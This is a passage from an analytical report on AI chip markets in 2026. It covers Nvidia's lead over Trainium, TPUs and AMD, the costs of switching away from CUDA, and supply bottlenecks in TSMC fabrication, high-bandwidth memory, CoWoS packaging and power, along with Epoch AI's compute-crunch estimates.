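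The comparison also depends on Nvidia's prices, which the company has room to lower. If Nvidia cut the price of the $40,000 GPU in the earlier example by a third, it would still earn a gross margin of about 62% on each one. That price cut would be slightly larger than OpenAI's reported saving of about 30%.

Trainium3 trails Nvidia's GPUs by much more in BF16 speed than in memory bandwidth, so these results do not show that it is cheaper for training. It could still be cheaper, but SemiAnalysis's comparison does not cover pretraining.

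### CUDA and the cost of switching

The usual explanation for Nvidia's lead is CUDA. Nvidia released it in 2007, and it has grown into a large collection of tools and libraries. These include cuBLAS, which multiplies matrices, and NCCL, which exchanges data between GPUs. Researchers have spent years building on these libraries and finding their faults.

Suppose a team trains a mixture-of-experts model in PyTorch on GB200s and wants to move to Trainium or TPUs. The code that defines the model's layers may need few changes, since PyTorch can pass each operation to a different library. Most of the work is in the code beneath and around the model.

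The team first has to replace its kernels, small programs that run directly on the chip. Developers write their own when the standard ones are too slow, for instance to combine several operations without going back to memory between them. One such kernel might rescale each token's activations by their average size. On an Nvidia GPU, it might divide a token's 16,384 activations among 256 threads. Each thread squares and adds 64 numbers, and the threads then combine their totals.

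Trainium doesn't have thousands of such threads, so its kernel would instead load a block of up to 128 rows into the chip's working memory and use the vector engine to add up the squares in each row. The mathematics is the same, but almost none of the code carries over. Attention kernels are much longer, and engineers tune them to the exact size and speed of a chip's memory.

Next, the team has to divide the model differently. A layout that spreads experts over an NVL72 rack's 72 GPUs won't fit a 64-chip Trainium2 group, and on a TPU torus it also matters which chips are neighbours. Memory varies between types of chip, so the team may have to change how many activations it keeps. The team also has to replace calls to NCCL, unless the new chip's software supports PyTorch's standard functions for exchanging data.

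Finally, the team has to show that the new program trains the model as well as the old one. One test is to train a small model on both chips with the same data and compare the losses. If the losses diverge, the cause could be a kernel, the compiler, a number format or an ordinary mistake. The team also needs new tools for finding slow code and failed chips.

This work costs about the same however many chips the team will use. Fifty engineers at $1 million a year each would cost $50 million, about 0.5% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. The same project would make no sense for a company that spends $20 million a year on chips. The largest developers may worry more about the delay, since those engineers could be working on the next model.

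CUDA therefore explains Nvidia's hold on smaller customers and research groups better than its hold on frontier pretraining. Google trains Gemini without CUDA, and Anthropic uses three chip families. CUDA still helps Nvidia indirectly at the frontier, because new researchers usually already know it and new methods usually appear in it first. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, which would give it the main website for sharing open models and some widely used software for running them.

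### Other explanations

**Networking** was once a clearer advantage than it is now. Nvidia sells the links inside a rack, the switches between racks and the software that uses them, so customers can buy a cluster whose parts already work together. Vera Rubin's NVLink carries 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU, twice the GB200's rate. In the November MLPerf round, going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs cut the time for the DeepSeek-V3 test from 16 minutes to about four, which is 97% of the ideal fourfold speedup.

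That efficiency does not extend to much larger clusters, at least on this test. In November, 1,024 GB300s took 8.03 minutes. In the June round, 8,192 GB300s, eight times as many, were about four times as fast, an efficiency of around 50%. The software changed between the two rounds, and large clusters may lose more efficiency on a test this short than in a real training run.

Rivals have also caught up in the number of chips they can connect. Google connects 9,216 Ironwood chips in a pod, Amazon connects 144 Trainium3 chips in a group, and AMD connects 72 chips in a Helios rack. AMD claims that Helios has 50% more bandwidth between racks than Nvidia's Vera Rubin (Martin, 2026, *The 10 Hottest AI Chips Of 2026*). Networking still gives Nvidia an advantage over chips such as Gaudi 3, which came in eight-chip servers, but no longer over its main competitors.

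**Availability** is harder for rivals to match. secwatch.observer lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle Cloud and Nebius among companies already receiving Vera Rubin systems. A developer can rent Nvidia GPUs from one cloud and later move to another without rewriting its kernels. Trainium is available only from Amazon until 2027, and most TPU customers still depend on Google's data centres. But Nvidia's wider availability is partly a result of its lead, because clouds stock the chips customers ask for.

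**Frequent new generations** make it hard for a rival to stay ahead for long. Nvidia shipped the B200 in late 2024, the B300 in mid-2025 and Vera Rubin in 2026. In SemiAnalysis's November comparison, Trainium3 had overtaken the GB300 on inference cost, but Vera Rubin was already ahead of both. Google and AMD now also release new chips about once a year, so Nvidia has to keep this pace to hold its position.

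**Early purchases of manufacturing capacity** may matter most while chips are scarce. Nvidia's supply commitments, its promises to buy parts and production from other companies, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter. The total is more than three times its quarterly revenue. A rival with an equally good chip can't take Nvidia's customers if it can't get enough chips made. Few companies have both the money and enough confidence in their future sales to make similar purchases.

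These advantages reinforce each other, so it is difficult to say how much of the lead each one explains. High sales pay for large supply orders and yearly designs, and widespread use gives programmers a reason to write for CUDA first. Intel's Gaudi lacked most of these advantages, so its failure doesn't show which one was decisive.

### Is the lead shrinking?

Nvidia's lead is probably shrinking among frontier developers, and faster in inference than in training. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all signed large contracts for other companies' chips. They have the resources to rewrite their software, and Nvidia's high margins give them a strong reason to do so.

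AI systems may make that rewriting easier. Chen and Patel write that Amazon's team is improving Trainium's software rapidly with the help of AI coding agents. Agents are well suited to writing kernels because a program can test whether a new version gives correct results and measure how fast it runs, so an agent can try hundreds of versions and keep the best. Faults that appear only after days on thousands of chips are harder for agents to fix, since each attempt to reproduce them is expensive.

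Nvidia can use the same agents to improve its own code, but they should help its rivals more, because much of CUDA's value to Nvidia comes from how expensive it is to replace. If agents cut the cost of a project from $50 million to $5 million, many more companies could consider switching. There is little evidence for this so far, and the remark about Amazon's team doesn't measure how much the agents contributed.

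The size of Nvidia's software lead is unsettled, and SemiAnalysis itself has published differing assessments. In October 2026, Chen and Patel wrote that Trainium's software was nowhere close to CUDA in maturity. Five weeks later, Chen and colleagues wrote that software had been a huge challenge for Trainium but no longer was. Both may be right, because the first article was about training and the second was mostly about inference.

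One reason Nvidia's lead may last is that developers keep training on chips for years after their release. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. If that holds for Blackwell, which first shipped in late 2024, developers will still be training frontier models on it in 2028. OpenAI, which has the largest known training run on Nvidia chips, also plans to train on 2 gigawatts of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems.

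Martin reports that Nvidia forecasts up to $428 billion of revenue this year and 75% growth next year. A rival would have to grow faster than that to gain share. Google and AMD could do so because they are starting from a smaller base, but Nvidia would still add more computing power than either of them if its forecast proved right.

Competition could reduce Nvidia's profits before it reduces its sales. The company expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% next quarter. Price cuts could cause such a fall, but so could more expensive memory or the early costs of producing Vera Rubin.

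A drop in total spending on AI infrastructure would hurt all chip companies, but Nvidia would also have $390 billion of supply commitments to meet or renegotiate. Martin notes that the research firm Gartner expects this spending to far exceed what the revenue it generates can justify.

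## What limits the supply of training chips?

In late 2026, the factories that make processors and memory limit the supply of training chips more than anything else. In 2024 and 2025, electricity was the most common obstacle to adding computing capacity. Nvidia GPUs, TPUs, Trainium chips and AMD GPUs all depend on the same few manufacturers, so switching between them helps only to a limited extent.

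The table follows an accelerator from design to installation and rates how tight each stage was.

| Stage | Main companies | Time to expand | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Broadcom | Often a year or more per chip | Not a limit | Not a limit | Not a limit |
| Fabrication | TSMC, using ASML's machines | Two to four years or more | Not the main limit | Tight by the end of the year | Among the tightest |
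| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Several years | Unclear | Among the tightest | Among the tightest |
| Packaging | TSMC | Seven to nine months or more for equipment | Tight | Among the tightest | Tight |
| Rack assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and others | Probably months | No sign of a general limit | No sign of a general limit | No sign of a general limit |
| Power | Utilities and data-centre developers | Months to years | Most common limit | Most common limit | Usually less tight than chips |

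Chip design rarely limits production, because a company can make millions of chips from one design. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip took nine months to reach production, far less than it takes to build a chip factory.

### Fabrication at TSMC

TSMC prints the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, on wafers. Epoch AI estimates that this happens about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships. Printing the smallest features requires extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.

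CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) describes how quickly chip fabrication became a bottleneck. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, which make Google's Ironwood and Nvidia's Vera Rubin, ran at around 70% of capacity in early 2025. By the end of the year they were near or above 100%, partly because TSMC postponed maintenance. In November 2025 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for advanced chips was about three times what TSMC could produce. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

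Much of this evidence comes from executives who benefit when customers or investors believe that chips are scarce. CNAS also uses the shortage to argue against selling chips to China. But rental prices also suggest a shortage. An H100 cost more to rent in early 2026 than it had several years before, although chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age.

TSMC can't add capacity quickly because a new factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer. The fab's clean rooms are a large part of the reason, since a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC and the main memory makers also spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, so the 2026 shortage partly reflects decisions they made when the AI boom was just beginning.

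Chip manufacturers had reason to be careful about adding capacity. During the chip shortage that followed the pandemic, customers ordered the same parts twice to be sure of getting them. Manufacturers expanded to meet that demand and then lost money when it disappeared.

TSMC is now expanding much faster. It plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, plus five or six elsewhere, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026). It expects its second Arizona fab to start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned. A newly announced 3-nanometre fab in Tainan will not start production until the first half of 2028.

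### High-bandwidth memory

TSMC makes the logic dies, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked thin memory dies. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so a manufacturer that switches a production line to HBM produces fewer gigabytes in total. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, which also made phones and laptops more expensive.

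Repeated booms and busts reduced the memory industry from over 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. These three cut investment in 2023 and 2024 because they were losing money, and new fabs take years to open. Epoch AI considers high-bandwidth memory perhaps the tightest limit on AI chips in late 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, also said that the bottleneck was memory and had previously been power.

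SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Its operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter of 2026, higher than Nvidia's gross margin, which suggests that customers have few alternatives.

Chip designers have responded by putting less memory on each chip. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, reports that some customers plan to move from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of eight. With eight stacks per accelerator, 960 dies are enough for ten accelerators with 12-die stacks or fifteen with 8-die stacks. The designer gets 50% more accelerators, each with a third less memory if the dies have the same capacity. SK Hynix says that higher-capacity dies in the next generation will make up for much of the loss.

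### Advanced packaging

TSMC combines the logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) about eight weeks before a chip ships. Its main method is Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS), which places them side by side on a layer of silicon that connects them with very fine wiring. Nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS, and a shortage of CoWoS capacity was the main limit on production in 2023.

TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity. The figures below for 2023 to 2025 are estimates that Epoch AI took from industry analysts. The later figures come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), except those for 2027, which come from Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026).

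| Year | CoWoS wafers per month | Status |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Estimate |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Estimate |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Estimate |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | Forecast |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Market rumour |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Reported plan |

Packaging has grown faster than fabrication because TSMC can often add equipment without waiting years for a new fab. But the number of finished chips may grow more slowly than the number of wafers, because packages are getting larger and fewer fit on each wafer. TSMC already produces packages five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and it is developing versions nine and fourteen times that area.

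Early in 2026, SemiAnalysis described CoWoS supply as "tight but easing". Even so, a shortage reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast for Google's 2026 TPU production from four million chips to three million. By July, Wei was calling capacity "extremely tight", according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). Some designers are looking at other suppliers, including Intel, which has a rival packaging method, EMIB.

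### Racks and power

Server manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the chips into racks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had sold about 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks by the end of 2025. Problems with cooling or cables can delay individual systems, but none of the executives whose statements CNAS collected named rack assembly as the main bottleneck.

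Power is hard to add quickly because a new grid connection can take years, although xAI got its first site running within months, partly by installing gas turbines. According to CNAS, power was the most common limit on new AI capacity in 2024 and 2025, and chips became the most common limit in 2026. Epoch AI concluded that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main bottlenecks in 2025. The findings are compatible because Epoch AI studied how many chips the industry could make, while CNAS studied what stopped companies from adding computing capacity.

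The tightest limit also differs between companies. Microsoft was still most worried about energy in late 2025, while OpenAI said in early 2026 that its main problem had moved from power to chips. When companies expect to lack power, they order fewer chips and manufacturers add less capacity, which can leave chips scarce once power is available.

董 reports that SK Hynix estimates cloud companies have more than doubled their secured power capacity in a year. That power may take years to reach a working data centre, so the estimate does not show that power is plentiful in 2026.

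### What a one-gigawatt site needs

A simple example shows how much one large data centre takes from each of these stages. Assume that each chip uses 1,000 watts. Epoch AI estimates that a site's total power use is roughly twice that of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling need power too. With 192 gigabytes of HBM per chip, a site with one gigawatt of power would need:

1,000,000,000 watts ÷ (1,000 × 2) = 500,000 chips

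500,000 × 192 = 96 million gigabytes of HBM

That is about five times as many chips as OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-6 Astra. The wafers for this much HBM could otherwise make 288 to 384 million gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 18 to 24 million 16-gigabyte laptops. If one CoWoS wafer holds 15 chips, a rough assumption, packaging all the chips would take about 33,000 wafers, or around eight days of TSMC's expected CoWoS output at the end of 2026.

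Epoch AI puts Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1.1 gigawatts and 700,000 H100-equivalents. If all its chips are Trainium2, the site has roughly 1.06 million chips with 96 gigabytes each, or 102 million gigabytes of HBM. It has twice as many chips as the example, but each uses about half the power and has half the memory, so the total memory is nearly the same.

At the 3 to 4 kilowatts assumed earlier for each of the newer Vera Rubin GPUs, one gigawatt would support only 250,000 to 333,000 of them, though each would do much more computation than an older chip.

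### Why other chips give only partial relief

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM, measured by value) in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. Phones and other products used most of the remaining wafers. Epoch AI inferred these shares from estimated chip sales and the amount of silicon and memory in each chip, so they are approximate, but modest errors could not explain such a large gap.

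At that point, AI companies could still get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they could take little HBM or packaging from other industries. An extra TPU therefore tended to use memory and packaging that could have gone into an Nvidia GPU. Logic wafers also became harder to get as Nvidia, Google and Amazon moved to 3-nanometre chips, which only some of TSMC's lines can make.

Little public information is available on each buyer's share in 2026. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced fabrication and packaging, while Amazon's chip division was getting more 3-nanometre capacity. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that the bank Morgan Stanley expects demand for processors that run AI agents to raise AMD's share of CoWoS in 2027 and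 lower Nvidia's. If these are mostly ordinary server processors, AMD's larger share won't provide many more GPUs for training.

Switching to a different chip can worsen the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Trainium3 has about 113 gigabytes of HBM per H100-equivalent, compared with 74 for the GB200. A developer would therefore need about 50% more HBM to get the same peak 8-bit speed from Trainium3, which makes it an expensive way to add computing power for pretraining.

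Older chips also compete with newer ones for the same supplies. When uncertainty over export controls held up H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved some of its TSMC capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin.

Using several chip families still helps an individual developer, because each designer has reserved its own share of factory capacity. A developer that can use TPUs has access to Google's share as well as Nvidia's. These shares can also grow quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. Their total computing power grew faster, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because more of them were newer models.

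### Growth in computing power

Despite these limits, the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. That average includes a surge in 2023, when the computing power added each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Since 2024, Epoch AI finds, quarterly additions have grown only about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. If that continues, growth in the total will eventually slow to the same rate. It may already be close, since Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the total had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

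Better chips provide part of this growth. The performance of a single chip has increased about 1.6 times a year since 2015, so growth of 2.5 times a year would require only about 60% more chips each year. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year, so AI companies have had to take a growing share of its wafers.

Chips remain useful for frontier training for several years, so each year's production adds to the supply. Epoch AI found a median lifespan of 3.9 years across five chip designs, from Nvidia's V100 onwards, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. For earlier chips, the median was 2.6 years. Epoch AI counted only models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

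Five designs are a small sample, and Epoch AI did not know which chips had trained 24 of the 88 frontier models in this period. It also measured each design's lifespan up to a model's publication, which can come months after training ends. Going by the median, the H100, released in 2022, should be near the end of its time in frontier training, although developers can keep using it for inference and experiments. A long shortage may extend these lifespans. Meta, for example, decided to keep some older data centres in service for longer because it couldn't get new servers fast enough.

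### How scarcity changes developers' choices

Chip buyers now commit to supplies years in advance. Nam reports that long-term agreements cover more than half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company has signed 14 major customers, usually for five years, and takes deposits to ensure they go through with their orders. 권 (2026) reports in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* that Samsung has contracts with ten large customers and is negotiating with ten more. Samsung aims to commit 60 to 70% of its 2030 memory capacity through long-term contracts. Nvidia, with $390 billion of supply commitments, and Anthropic, with its cloud contracts, are also securing supply in advance.

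Such agreements give memory manufacturers the confidence to build fabs, but they leave less memory for companies that cannot predict their needs or pay a deposit. A new chip designer could be unable to get memory even for an excellent product.

The shortage of chips also leads AI developers to rent computing power from rivals. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of xAI's Colossus 1, and Meta has reportedly agreed to rent TPUs from Google. The owner gives up computing power it could use for its own models, but earns money from capacity it may not need right away. The renter avoids the wait for new chips by using ones that are already installed and running.

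Elon Musk's companies are also planning their own chip fab, called Terafab. 张 reports that TSMC is discussing a partnership but insists on running any plant it is involved in. Since fabs take years to build, Terafab won't provide any training chips soon.

A developer's chips can't be used for research while they serve customers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that the company's most intense internal conversations were about how to divide computing power. A developer short of chips can raise prices, limit use, train smaller models or run fewer experiments. In March 2026, Anthropic freed capacity by making users reach their session limits sooner during busy weekday hours.

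### Epoch AI's analysis of a compute crunch

In May 2026, Epoch AI examined whether demand for AI output would outgrow the hardware. It estimated how quickly all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could serve Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These GPUs provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power.

The researchers calculated how long the arithmetic and memory reads would take, then adjusted the results to match 111 real tests. They estimated that a GB200 rack could generate about 400,000 tokens per second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and that all the racks together could generate 20 billion. With 128,000 tokens of input, as in a long coding session, the total fell to 500 million.

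Epoch AI estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, based partly on how heavily software engineers at Apple and Meta used AI. It also estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to capacity would grow about 2.9-fold each year.

The date of a shortage depends heavily on the starting levels of demand and capacity. If demand was 200 million tokens per second and capacity 20 billion, demand would catch up after a little over four years. If demand was 4 billion tokens per second and most of it came from long coding sessions, the shortage had already begun. The growth rate of demand is also uncertain, because token counts combine large and small models, and a search summary needs much less computing power than a coding agent.

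In November, Epoch AI reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, up from 3.4-fold in its earlier analysis. The faster growth would delay a shortage but not prevent one if demand kept growing tenfold.

A shortage of inference capacity would affect training because many chips can do both. If customers pay more for each token, a developer gives up more revenue by keeping chips for training. The largest developers can still expand somewhat, since Epoch AI finds that other companies use most of the world's AI computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their computing power faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Their share cannot grow indefinitely, and once it stops growing, the size of their training runs may depend much more directly on how fast factories expand.

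### Supply in late 2026

Most of the evidence from October 2026 suggests that supply will tighten further in 2027. In April, Wei said supply could meet demand in 2027, but by October TSMC expected that year to be tighter than 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. The company said it had checked its customers' finances, power supplies and data-centre construction. It said demand still exceeded supply and chipmaking equipment was in short supply. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that Wei could not predict whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders as TSMC expanded.

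SK Hynix said that it had effectively sold all its HBM and ordinary memory through 2029, counting orders still under negotiation, and that requests for HBM were more than twice what it could supply. Samsung had sold all its HBM for 2027 and expected memory supply to remain tight in 2028. Supply-chain sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* said TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20%, though TSMC had not confirmed this.

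Manufacturers have an interest in describing demand as strong, and some customers may again be ordering more than they need, though the deposits make that less likely than it was during the pandemic. SK Hynix is still hedging by planning to put up the buildings for new fabs early but open their clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*.

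If developers bought fewer chips, the wait for them would shorten within months, while most of the fabs now under construction will not add chips until 2027 or later. Asian chip shares fell sharply in October as investors worried about a slowdown in AI development, the cost of borrowing and whether AI companies could pay for their plans.
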